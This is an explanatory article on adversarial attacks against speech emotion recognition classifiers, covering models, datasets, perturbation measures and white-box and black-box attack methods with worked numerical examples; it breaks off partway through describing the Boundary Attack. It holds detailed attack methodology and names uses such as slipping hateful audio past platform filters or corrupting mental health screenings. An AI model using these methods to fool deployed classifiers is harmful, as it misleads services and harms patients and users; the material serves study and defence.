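# Adversarial attacks on speech emotion recognition: how white-box and black-box methods compare

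## Speech emotion classifiers and the ways they can be attacked

Speech emotion recognition (SER) means automatically assigning an emotion to recorded speech. Most SER models are classifiers that take a clip a few seconds long and return one label from a fixed list, such as anger, happiness, sadness or neutral. Others return scores on continuous scales, mainly arousal (how agitated or calm the voice sounds) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion seems). Researchers have proposed SER for voice assistants, call centres, cars, games and mental health care. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) reviewed the stated purposes of 88 SER papers. The most common purpose was to make machines respond better to the people using them. Sixteen of the papers named healthcare.

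Like most neural networks, these classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies them. The difference between the changed input and the original is called the perturbation. Ideally for the attacker, the perturbation changes the model's prediction, for example from happiness to sadness, while a listener hears no difference. An attacker who knows the model's weights, and can therefore compute its gradients, can mount a white-box attack. One who sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all, is limited to a black-box attack. White-box attacks should do more damage because the attacker knows more, but this is hard to test on speech because the published experiments differ in the models they attack, the point at which the perturbation enters the system, and how they measure its size.

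### From a recording to a label

A three-second recording of a happy sentence, sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list of 48,000 sound pressure measurements. Models convert these measurements to an emotion label in three main ways.

The oldest of the three types first converts sound into an image called a log-Mel spectrogram. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) built classifiers of this type for German, Italian and English in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*. They trimmed the silence from each recording, cut long clips into three-second pieces and looped short ones to fill three seconds. They then applied a Fourier transform to 23-millisecond windows, starting every 11.5 milliseconds, to measure the sound's energy at each frequency. A bank of 128 filters pools these energies into bands on the Mel scale, which roughly follows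 human pitch perception by using wider bands at higher frequencies. Taking the logarithm of the result gives the log-Mel spectrogram, here a grid of 128 bands by 261 time steps.

The network then processes the grid much like an image. Three convolutional layers pass small filters over it to detect local patterns, and pooling layers between them shrink the result. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent layer designed for sequences, combines the detected patterns. The last layer has one unit per emotion and outputs probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable emotion becomes the label. Facchinetti and colleagues kept five emotions for each language and dropped anger from all three languages, partly to balance the classes, so their models never had to recognise the emotion that listeners tend to identify most easily.

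Networks that take the second route skip the spectrogram and learn their own filters from the 48,000 samples. In *STAA-Net*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) attacked two such networks, which they call Emo18 and Zhao19. Emo18 has three convolutional layers and Zhao19 has four, followed in both by two LSTM layers. Both networks are small, with somewhat over a million parameters each.

The third route starts from a large model pretrained on a great deal of speech. In wav2vec 2.0, a convolutional encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, relates each vector to the others in the clip. Pretraining needs no emotion labels, because the model learns by masking stretches of speech and distinguishing the correct representation for each gap from incorrect ones. HuBERT has a similar architecture but learns to predict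 categories of sound for the masked frames, and WavLM extends HuBERT by, among other things, training on overlapping utterances. To make an emotion classifier, developers add a small output network and continue training on labelled clips, which is called fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues did this with wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, each with about 90 million parameters and pretrained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They froze the convolutional encoder and added two linear layers.

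The larger models are clearly more accurate. On DEMoS, an Italian dataset, they labelled 91 to 92% of the test clips correctly, against 72 to 79% for the two small networks. On the English dataset IEMOCAP, accuracy fell to about 67% for the larger models and 52% for the small ones, although the task involved only four emotions, compared with seven on DEMoS. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on where the recordings and their labels come from.

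### The recordings and the trouble with "correct"

Six datasets recur in the literature on attacks. IEMOCAP is the most popular in SER generally, used in 41% of the papers that Wong and colleagues surveyed, followed by EmoDB at 17% and RAVDESS at 9%.

| Dataset | Language | Speakers | Size | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB | German | 10 actors | 817 sentences, 281 of them missing from the original release | Acted |
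| EMOVO | Italian | 6 actors | 588 clips | Acted |
| RAVDESS | English | 24 actors | 1,440 spoken clips | Acted |
| IEMOCAP | English | 10 actors | 10,039 speaker turns, about 12 hours | Acted, partly improvised |
| DEMoS | Italian | 68 students | 9,365 emotional and 332 neutral clips | Induced |
| FAU-AIBO | German | 51 children | About 9 hours | Spontaneous |

Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, describe 7,356 recordings, but that total includes song and video. The spoken part is much smaller and more uniform. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* reports 60 utterances per actor from 24 actors, all using one of two sentences about kids or dogs by a door. Facchinetti and colleagues give 7,356 as the number of speech samples. This must be a mistake, because they also describe RAVDESS as about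 two and a half times the size of EMOVO.

Actors produce clear emotions, and the original release of EmoDB kept only the clearest clips, those with an emotion that at least 80% of twenty listeners recognised. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025), in *EmoDB 2.0*, have published the 281 clips that failed this test. They note that recent models score almost perfectly on the old selection, and that actors tend to overdo an emotion they do not feel. For a less strict check of EMOVO, Costantini, Iadarola and colleagues, in *EMOVO Corpus*, asked 24 listeners to choose between two emotions for each clip. They report about 80% accuracy overall, but only 65% for joy.

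The two datasets without actors have a different kind of label. In FAU-AIBO, children gave spoken orders to Sony's robot dog while a hidden operator controlled it, so their annoyance was real. Parada-Cabaleiro, Costantini and colleagues (2019) built DEMoS by putting students into a mood with music, memories, film scenes or pictures and then having them read emotional texts aloud. Each clip is labelled with the emotion the procedure was meant to produce. When the researchers looked for typical examples, they removed 3,128 clips because the speakers had reported feeling something else, and after several other filters only 1,564 remained. Chang and colleagues trained and attacked their models on all 9,365 clips.

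IEMOCAP is the clearest example of how much listeners can disagree about emotion. Busso and colleagues (2008), in *IEMOCAP*, had three people rate each turn using the video and the preceding dialogue. One emotion got more votes than any other in 74.6% of turns. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.27 over the whole dataset. When six of the actors rated their own improvised dialogues, they matched the label chosen by the raters 60% of the time. The raters themselves matched it 79% of the time, though their own votes had helped to choose it.

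Replaying a recording usually settles a dispute over a word in a transcript, but often not one over the speaker's emotion, and this affects how much a successful attack means. Busso and colleagues found that raters often confused happiness with excitement, and anger with frustration. If an attack switches a model's prediction between two such emotions, the new label may only be one that one of the clip's three raters had already chosen. Chang and colleagues, following common practice, avoid part of the problem by merging excitement with happiness and leaving out frustration, which reduces IEMOCAP to 5,531 clips in four classes.

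### Measuring the size of a change

Write the original clip as x, the perturbation as δ and the model as f. The adversarial example is x + δ. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the attacker looks for a small δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) stands for the label the model chooses. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the new label t in advance and needs f(x + δ) = t. With seven emotions, an untargeted attacker has six acceptable outcomes and a targeted one has a single outcome, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

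The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in three ways. The L0 size is the number of samples that change. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity size is the largest single difference. These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose amplitudes run from −1 to 1, and compare a faint hiss that shifts each of a clip's 48,000 samples by 0.01 with a click that shifts one sample by 0.5. The hiss is one-fiftieth the size of the click by L-infinity, but more than four times larger by L2 (about 2.2 against 0.5) and 48,000 times larger by L0. None of the three measures was designed to predict which perturbation a listener would notice first.

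Attackers usually work within a budget, a ceiling on one of these sizes. Most audio attacks limit L2 or L-infinity, because finding the smallest L0 change is computationally intractable in general. Chang and colleagues try to change as few samples as possible while keeping every change below 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP.

### How much the attacker can see

Suppose the model gives the happy clip a probability of 0.62 for happiness and 0.25 for sadness. An attacker with the weights can compute, in one backward pass through the network, how a tiny change to each of the 48,000 samples would move those probabilities. The attacker can use this result, called the gradient, to choose which direction to change all the samples at once.

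An attacker who sees only the scores has to experiment. They alter part of the clip, submit it, and see that the score for happiness has dropped to 0.60, which is progress but uses a query. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can't see any progress until the label changes from "happiness" to another emotion. An attacker with no access at all can try a transfer attack, in which they compute the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the victim model. They can also add noise or distortion that causes errors in classifiers in general.

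The term "black-box" covers everything in the last paragraph, and papers use it for quite different situations. The two black-box attacks that Facchinetti and colleagues tested both query the victim model repeatedly. Chang and colleagues use the term for a transfer attack, which makes no queries to the victim. A claim that black-box attacks are weaker than white-box attacks, or nearly as strong, is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of black-box attack it refers to.

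All of these attacks target a finished model at test time. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) instead studies poisoning, in which the attacker plants mislabelled clips with a hidden audio trigger in the training data.

### Changing the sound or changing the spectrogram

When a classifier uses a spectrogram, an attack can perturb either the waveform or the spectrogram computed from it. Chang and colleagues perturb the waveform, so every adversarial example is a playable sound file. Facchinetti and colleagues perturb the log-Mel spectrogram that their network takes as input. This is easier for a gradient attack, because the gradient does not have to be computed back through the steps that produced the spectrogram.

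The drawback is that a changed grid may not correspond to any sound. The spectrogram keeps the energy in each band but discards the phase, the exact timing of the waves, so anyone who wants to hear the grid has to guess the phase. A more serious obstacle is that neighbouring cells measure overlapping parts of the sound. Each window in the pipeline above shares half its samples with the next, so neighbouring columns cannot vary independently. Neighbouring rows cannot either. A 23-millisecond window can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 43 hertz apart, and the lowest of the 128 Mel bands are closer together than that, so adjacent bands at the bottom of the grid largely measure the same energy. An attack that raises one cell there and lowers the cell beside it may produce a combination that no recording could give. Software can find a sound whose spectrogram comes close, but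 the model would then receive that sound's spectrogram, which may lack the fine differences that fooled it.

An attack on the grid is therefore mostly a test of the network. It would become a practical threat if the attacker could alter the features before they reach the classifier, for instance where a phone computes the spectrogram and sends it to a server. Perturbation limits do not carry over between the two settings, because a shift of 0.01 in a standardised log-energy has no fixed equivalent in sound pressure. Some early evidence suggests that attackers lose little by working on the waveform. According to Facchinetti and colleagues, the first published attack on SER altered the raw audio, and its perturbations were smaller and more effective than changes to Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum that many older models used as input.

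### Who would want to

Chang and colleagues imagine people who want to get hateful speech past the filters of a social network or gaming platform, and attackers who tamper with recordings in a mental health screening so that patients receive the wrong diagnosis. Facchinetti and colleagues give examples of possible harm: a call centre could mistake an irritated customer for a happy one, a police lie detector could mark a truthful suspect as deceptive, and software that scores job interviews could rate a nervous candidate as hostile. Neither paper documents a real case.

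The attacker may also be the speaker. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that people regard their emotions as private and emotion recognition as invasive. They also cite patent applications that treat the output of workplace systems as an accurate measure of employees' feelings that can inform hiring and firing. Someone speaking to such a system by phone has a reason to want every sentence classified as neutral.

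These people would differ in their access to the classifier and their time to prepare. A company testing its own classifier can compute the gradients. Someone uploading a recording has time to prepare it but can at best see how the platform reacts. They can, however, use wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM as a surrogate, since the weights of both are public. The caller has the hardest task, because the audio does not exist until they speak. Chang and colleagues stress speed for this reason, arguing that an attacker would want to generate the perturbation on a mobile device and add it while the victim is still speaking.

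## How attacks with access to the model's gradients work

Most of the gradient attacks that researchers run on emotion classifiers come from image recognition, where the seven best-known ones appeared between 2014 and 2018. Three of them increase the model's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Two set no limit and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The remaining two try to change the label by altering as few input values as possible.

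The same small example works for all seven. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only happiness from sadness, and its input is three numbers (features) instead of 48,000. It computes the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b,

where b is a constant, and returns happiness if the score is positive and sadness if it is negative. One happy clip scores 0.7. To change its label, an attacker must lower the score by just over 0.7. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), and it is the same for every input. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input changes, and most of the differences between the attacks come from how they deal with that.

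### Raising the loss within a fixed budget

A classifier's loss, written J, is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it. The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined as

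x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ε is the budget. Every input value moves by exactly ε, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if it doesn't. The attack takes only one backward pass through the network.

In the example, the attacker lowers the first feature, raises the second and lowers the third, each by ε. The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, so the label flips at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. No perturbation with a smaller L-infinity size can flip it, because each feature already lowers the score as much as a change of size ε allows.

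The same sum shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and the log-Mel spectrogram described earlier has 33,408. Random noise of the same size is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel out. Even with three features, moving each one up or down by 0.2 gives eight combinations, and only one lowers the score by the full 0.7.

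Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work on them too. They listed the LSTM, which many emotion classifiers use, among the components designed to behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

A single large step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be misleading further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. In their basic iterative method (BIM), each step is

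xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))),

where α is the step size. The clip function takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and brings it back to the limit. It also keeps every value within the range allowed for an image.

On the linear example, BIM has no advantage over FGSM because the gradient never changes. Four steps of 0.05 end at the same point as one step of 0.2. Three steps stop at 0.15 and leave the score at 0.175, so the model still predicts happiness. Setting too few steps therefore keeps BIM from reaching the stated limit. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by changing each pixel by one intensity level per step and allowing slightly more steps than needed to reach the limit.

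Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated all such attacks as ways to find the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss. Their preferred method was projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projection" means moving a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as BIM's clipping. PGD's main addition to BIM is a random starting point within the budget, so the attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

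PGD's reputation as the strongest attack that uses only gradients rests on a conjecture. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and from this the researchers inferred that other gradient attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that their runs might have missed isolated points with a much higher loss, and they tested only images.

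In practice, BIM and PGD differ little. Facchinetti and colleagues attacked emotion classifiers using a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents the library, describes the library's BIM as PGD with an L-infinity budget and no random start.

### Finding the smallest change that is enough

An attacker with no fixed limit on perturbation size can calculate how far the clip is from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat and the shortest path to it follows the gradient. In the example, the L2 length of the gradient is √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) = 2.29, so the boundary is 0.7/2.29 = 0.31 away. The perturbation that reaches it, about (−0.27, +0.13, −0.07), changes each feature in proportion to its weight, whereas FGSM changes them all by the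 same amount.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this calculation repeatedly to a network with a curved boundary. At each step, it treats the boundary as flat, moves to where that flat boundary would be, and recomputes the gradient there. It stops once the label changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

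With more than two emotions, DeepFool has to find the nearest boundary. For each alternative emotion, it divides the gap between that emotion's score and the current emotion's score by the length of that gap's gradient. The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the emotion with the second-highest score. If a third emotion in the example scored 1.0 below happiness, but the gradient of that gap had a length of 5, its boundary would be only 0.2 away, closer than the boundary with sadness at 0.31.

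In tests on image classifiers, DeepFool's perturbations were on average about five times smaller than FGSM's, and more than ten times smaller on the large ImageNet dataset. However, the comparison favours DeepFool because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured size by L2, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not. They also gave FGSM a single ε for all the images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them, so FGSM changed every image by the same amount, including those that needed much less. DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which gives 0.2 on the linear example, the same as FGSM, without the attacker having to choose ε.

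DeepFool takes the nearest boundary at each step and never reconsiders, so it may miss a shorter route. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched more thoroughly. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation and a penalty for failure at the same time:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), with h(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Z_t is the network's raw score for the target emotion, before the last layer turns scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the other emotions. With κ set to 0, the penalty disappears as soon as Z_t reaches Z_other. A larger κ makes the search continue until the model assigns the wrong label with high confidence.

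The constant c sets how much success matters relative to the size of the change. In the example, with sadness as the target, c = 0.1 makes the penalty too weak, so the attack moves the input 0.11 towards the boundary and stops with the score still at 0.44. For any c above about 0.27, the minimum is on the boundary, at the same distance of 0.31 that DeepFool finds. The right value differs for each input, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary.

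They also needed to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with more sophisticated optimisers, so they rewrote each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any u, and searched over u. For a waveform between −1 and 1, tanh(u) alone would keep the values in range.

Of the seven penalties that Carlini and Wagner compared, the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, the ordinary training loss. When a model is confident, that loss is almost flat around the original image, so c has to be huge to start the search moving and is then far too large later. FGSM, BIM and PGD normally use the training loss too, but the flatness affects them less because they keep only the sign of the gradient.

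The Carlini-Wagner attack takes far more computation than FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation per image. When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. Chang and colleagues used the penalty without the search, to train a separate network that generates perturbations for speech. A paper that mentions the "Carlini-Wagner loss" may therefore not have run the Carlini-Wagner attack.

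### Changing only a few values

Sometimes an attacker would rather make a large change to a few values than a small change to all of them. In the example, the attacker would choose the first feature because it has the largest weight. Lowering it by 0.7/2 = 0.35 is enough to flip the label.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), introduced by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chooses values in this way for a network. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes. From it the attack computes a rating for every input i and a target label t:

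S(i) = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|,

where F_j is the output for label j. The rating is zero if raising the input would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other labels. The attack changes the input with the highest rating by a fixed amount θ, recomputes the table and continues until the model returns the target label or too many inputs have changed. A second version of the formula picks out inputs to lower.

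With θ = 0.1, JSMA would lower the first feature four times, for a total change of 0.4, slightly more than needed. If it could only raise values, it would have to raise the second feature by more than 0.7, twice the change needed in the first. So the result depends partly on θ and on which directions of change the experimenter allows.

In practice, very few single inputs satisfy both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs in which one input compensates for the other. On handwritten digits, this reached the chosen target 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels. But the search is much larger for audio. A digit image has 784 pixels, or about 307,000 pairs, while a spectrogram with 33,408 cells has 558 million pairs and a three-second waveform has more than a billion.

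*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) introduced a method that needs less computation. It minimises the L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes, instead of the intractable L0 size. For a flat boundary, the smallest L1 change alters only the feature with the largest weight, which again gives 0.35.

A large change to one value can easily push it outside the valid range. When Modas and colleagues ran an L1 version of DeepFool on ImageNet, it fooled the model on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels. Once they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

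SparseFool therefore keeps each value within its limits as it makes changes. It uses ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, treats the boundary as flat there, and changes the single value with the largest weight. If that value reaches its limit, SparseFool leaves it there and changes the value with the next largest weight. If the first feature in the example can fall by only 0.2, that takes 0.4 off the score, and raising the second feature by 0.3 takes off the remaining 0.3. Because a real boundary curves, SparseFool may have to repeat the procedure. A parameter λ makes it aim beyond the boundary, so it succeeds more often and in fewer rounds but changes more values. On handwritten digits, it changed about a third as many pixels as JSMA and was nearly five times faster.

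The three solutions to the linear example, ignoring any limits on the features, look like this:

| What the attacker minimises | Change to the three features | Features changed | L2 size | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change (L-infinity) | −0.20, +0.20, −0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | −0.27, +0.13, −0.07 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Number of changes (L0) | −0.35, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

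Each attack is the best, or joint best, by its own measure, but a fair comparison has to measure all the perturbations in the same way. The L-infinity attack's figure of 0.20 doesn't show that it is stronger than the L2 attack with 0.31, because the largest change in a perturbation can never exceed its Euclidean length.

### What changes when the input is speech

All seven attacks need the gradient with respect to whatever the attacker can change. If the attacker changes the waveform and the classifier uses a log-Mel spectrogram, the backward pass has to go through the network and then through the spectrogram computation. The core steps of this computation are differentiable. The Fourier transform and the Mel filters are weighted sums, and squaring and taking logarithms have simple derivatives.

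The logarithm makes the gradient less reliable. The logarithm's slope is one divided by the energy, so the same added energy has a thousand times more effect on a cell with a thousandth of the energy. But the effect shrinks quickly as the cell's energy rises, so a prediction based on the initial slope soon becomes wrong. This is a reason to prefer several small steps to one large one.

Preparing the clip can be a bigger obstacle. When the pipeline trims silence, as Facchinetti and colleagues' does, a perturbation added before trimming could change where the silence ends and shift the entire grid. The gradient does not capture this effect. Also, if a separate program computes the spectrogram and saves it to a file, the backward pass stops at the file and does not reach the audio.

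An attacker can compute gradients through recurrent layers such as LSTMs. For a clip of fixed length, an LSTM can be written as a chain with one copy of the layer per time step, and training already involves computing gradients through this chain. The chain has no loops, so it fits the assumption by Papernot and colleagues that the network has none.

Facchinetti and colleagues say LSTM units are a source of strong nonlinearity, which complicates gradient attacks, while Goodfellow and colleagues describe LSTMs as nearly linear by design. Both are partly right. An LSTM carries its memory from one time step to the next mainly by addition, but it also has gates that depend on the input and multiply what passes through. If the gates cause the loss to curve sharply, the single-step FGSM should lose more effectiveness than the iterative BIM and PGD. Facchinetti and colleagues cite earlier work on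 audio in which iterative attacks were more effective than single-step ones.

An attacker who perturbs the spectrogram instead of the waveform has to turn it back into sound. One way is to reuse the phase of the original recording, spread the energy of each Mel band back over its frequencies, and invert the Fourier transform. The attacker then has to compute a spectrogram from the new sound and classify it again, because the conversion may have undone the attack.

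Attacks that change few values lose the most in this conversion. In Facchinetti and colleagues' pipeline, each window covers 368 samples, so changing one spectrogram cell means changing hundreds of audio samples. Conversely, changing one audio sample can alter 256 cells, because the sample falls within two overlapping windows and the resulting click spreads its energy over all 128 bands.

Spectrogram values also have no natural limits. Pixels run from 0 to 255 and waveforms usually from −1 to 1, but a standardised log-energy has no fixed maximum. Carlini-Wagner and SparseFool both need limits, so the experimenter has to choose them. If the limits are too wide, an attack may succeed by giving one cell a value that no speech recording would produce.

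Networks that take the raw waveform avoid these conversions, since the gradient goes directly to the samples. However, the number of samples makes attacks harder. Chang and colleagues give this as one reason why attacks that change few pixels do not carry over easily to speech. The other is that such attacks may not use the order of the samples in time.

### What the mathematics guarantees

On a neural network, BIM, which takes several steps, usually does more damage than the single-step FGSM because it corrects its direction, but it can also get stuck. On a linear model, FGSM is already optimal and BIM can at best equal it. Kurakin and colleagues saw both outcomes when they attacked an image classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. BIM did more damage than FGSM when each pixel could change by less than 48 intensity levels out of 255, but stopped improving beyond that. FGSM's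 damage kept growing until, at 128 levels, accuracy was almost zero and people could no longer recognise the images either. To guarantee that several steps are never worse than one, an attacker has to try FGSM as well and keep the better result.

The best possible attack can't become weaker as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a budget of 0.1 is also allowed under a budget of 0.2. An actual attack such as FGSM can become weaker, because it always uses its full budget and may step past the region where the model is wrong. If the model predicts the correct label, happiness, for changes up to 0.2, sadness from 0.2 to 0.5, and happiness again beyond that, a step of 0.3 fools it but a step of 0.6 does not. When accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has missed perturbations it could have used, and evaluators look for this as one of the warning signs.

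If there is no limit on the size of a perturbation, a successful one almost always exists, because the attacker could in principle replace the original clip with any valid clip that the model labels differently. But a gradient search is not guaranteed to find one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, FGSM failed to fool the model on some images even with a very large ε. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried against it. Adversarial examples had existed for the distilled models, but the earlier attacks searched too poorly to find them.

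DeepFool, SparseFool and Carlini-Wagner should therefore change the model's prediction on nearly every clip, unless the experimenter stops them early or the gradients are faulty. Accuracy may not fall to zero, however, because the original forms of DeepFool and SparseFool stop when the prediction differs from the model's first prediction, whether or not that was correct. If a classifier mistakes a sad clip for a happy one, the attack may correct the mistake by changing the prediction to sadness.

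## How attacks without access to the model's gradients work

Without the model's weights, an attacker cannot compute its gradients by backpropagation. Some black-box attacks instead query the model for a score for every emotion, some query it for only the predicted label, and others do not query it at all.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

With scores, the attacker can measure the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. They raise one input value by a small amount h and query the model, then lower it by h and query again. The gradient for value i is approximately

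(g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. In the earlier example with three features and weights (2, −1, 0.5), six queries recover the gradient exactly, and the attacker can then use it for FGSM or any other gradient attack.

The number of queries grows with the number of values in the input. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, so a spectrogram of 128 by 261 cells, which has 33,408 values, needs 66,816 queries. Six seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second has 96,000 values and needs 192,000. An attack with ten steps needs ten such estimates. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) noted in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's image recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 192,000 queries would take an hour and 47 minutes. Playing that many six-second clips aloud to a device would take more than 13 days.

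The attacker can also change all the values at once in a random direction u. Multiplying the measured slope along u by u gives a rough estimate of the gradient. With u = (1, −1, 1), the score in the example changes by 3.5 per unit, so the estimate is (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). Averaging this with the estimates from (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) gives the exact gradient, (2, −1, 0.5).

This took eight queries instead of six, so random directions don't reduce the number of queries if the attacker wants the whole gradient. But they let the attacker stop early. After two queries along (1, 1, 1), the attacker knows that moving the opposite way lowers the score, and a step of 0.47 in each feature flips the label. The best perturbation needs only 0.2, so the attacker has used fewer queries but made a larger change.

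The same trade-off is much more severe on a spectrogram. Estimating the gradient from 100 random directions takes 200 queries, about 0.3% of the number needed for a full estimate. On average, a step along this estimate lowers the score about 5.5% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, since √(100/33,408) ≈ 0.055. Further rounds with new directions improve the perturbation's direction, but getting close to the smallest possible perturbation still takes roughly as many queries as there are inputs.

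An attacker can also save queries by searching over fewer values. If the attacker divides the spectrogram into blocks of 8 bands by 9 time steps and changes each block as a unit, only 464 values need testing, and a two-sided estimate takes 928 queries. The attack then misses any fine pattern inside a block, because the effects cancel if raising one cell helps the attack and raising its neighbour hurts it.

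*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes SGEA, an attack on speech-to-text systems that estimates the gradient from small batches of queries and selects which samples to change. SGEA still needs about 100,000 queries, according to *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024). The 2022 survey's comparison table lists SGEA as a white-box attack, although it works from the model's outputs, so surveys do not always apply these categories consistently.

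All these estimates depend on precise scores. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, most small changes to the input leave the reported score the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that randomness inside the model also interferes, because the score then varies even when the input doesn't.

### Searching by trial and selection

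Some attacks use scores without estimating a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls this approach random search. In the simplest version, the attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the score moves toward the attacker's goal.

A genetic algorithm improves many candidate clips at once, using only the model's scores. To turn a happy clip into a sad one, the attacker could make 100 copies with different faint noise and query the model for each copy's sadness score. The copies with the highest scores become parents. Each new copy combines audio samples from two parents and adds a little fresh noise (mutation). The attacker repeats this until the model labels a copy as sad. With 100 copies, 500 generations would take 50,000 queries. For an untargeted attack, the attacker selects the copies with the lowest happiness scores instead.

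Huynh and colleagues describe two genetic attacks on speech recognition models. The first targeted a small network that recognised single words. It made the model return the attacker's chosen word 87% of the time, and 89% of listeners still heard the original. The second targeted DeepSpeech, which transcribes whole sentences. It switched to gradient estimation once a candidate was close to the target, and succeeded only 35% of the time. An emotion classifier is more like the single-word network because it also chooses from a short list.

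The search becomes easier when the attacker changes only a few values. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed a single pixel per image, which they chose using differential evolution. For a colour image, each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and three colour values. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a search that starts with 400 such candidates. The algorithm makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces its parent if it leads the model to assign the correct label a lower probability. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink and the search takes smaller steps.

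Changing one pixel changed the label of 68% of the 32-by-32-pixel images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, but only 16% of the much larger images from ImageNet. PixelAttack, the version that Facchinetti and colleagues used on emotion classifiers, can change several cells of a spectrogram. Each cell needs three numbers, for its time step, frequency band and new value, so a search over ten cells involves 30 numbers instead of 33,408. Unlike JSMA, PixelAttack also doesn't rate every pair of cells. But even with a perfect search, changing ten cells may not be enough to alter the label.

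### Following the boundary with labels alone

When the service returns only a label, none of these methods can start from the original clip, because almost every small change to a happy clip still returns "happiness". Brendel and colleagues solved this by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original:

1. Find a starting point. In an untargeted attack, this can be random noise that the model gives some other label. In a targeted attack, it is a real clip with the target emotion.
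2. Make a small random change that keeps the input at the same distance from the original, and query the model.
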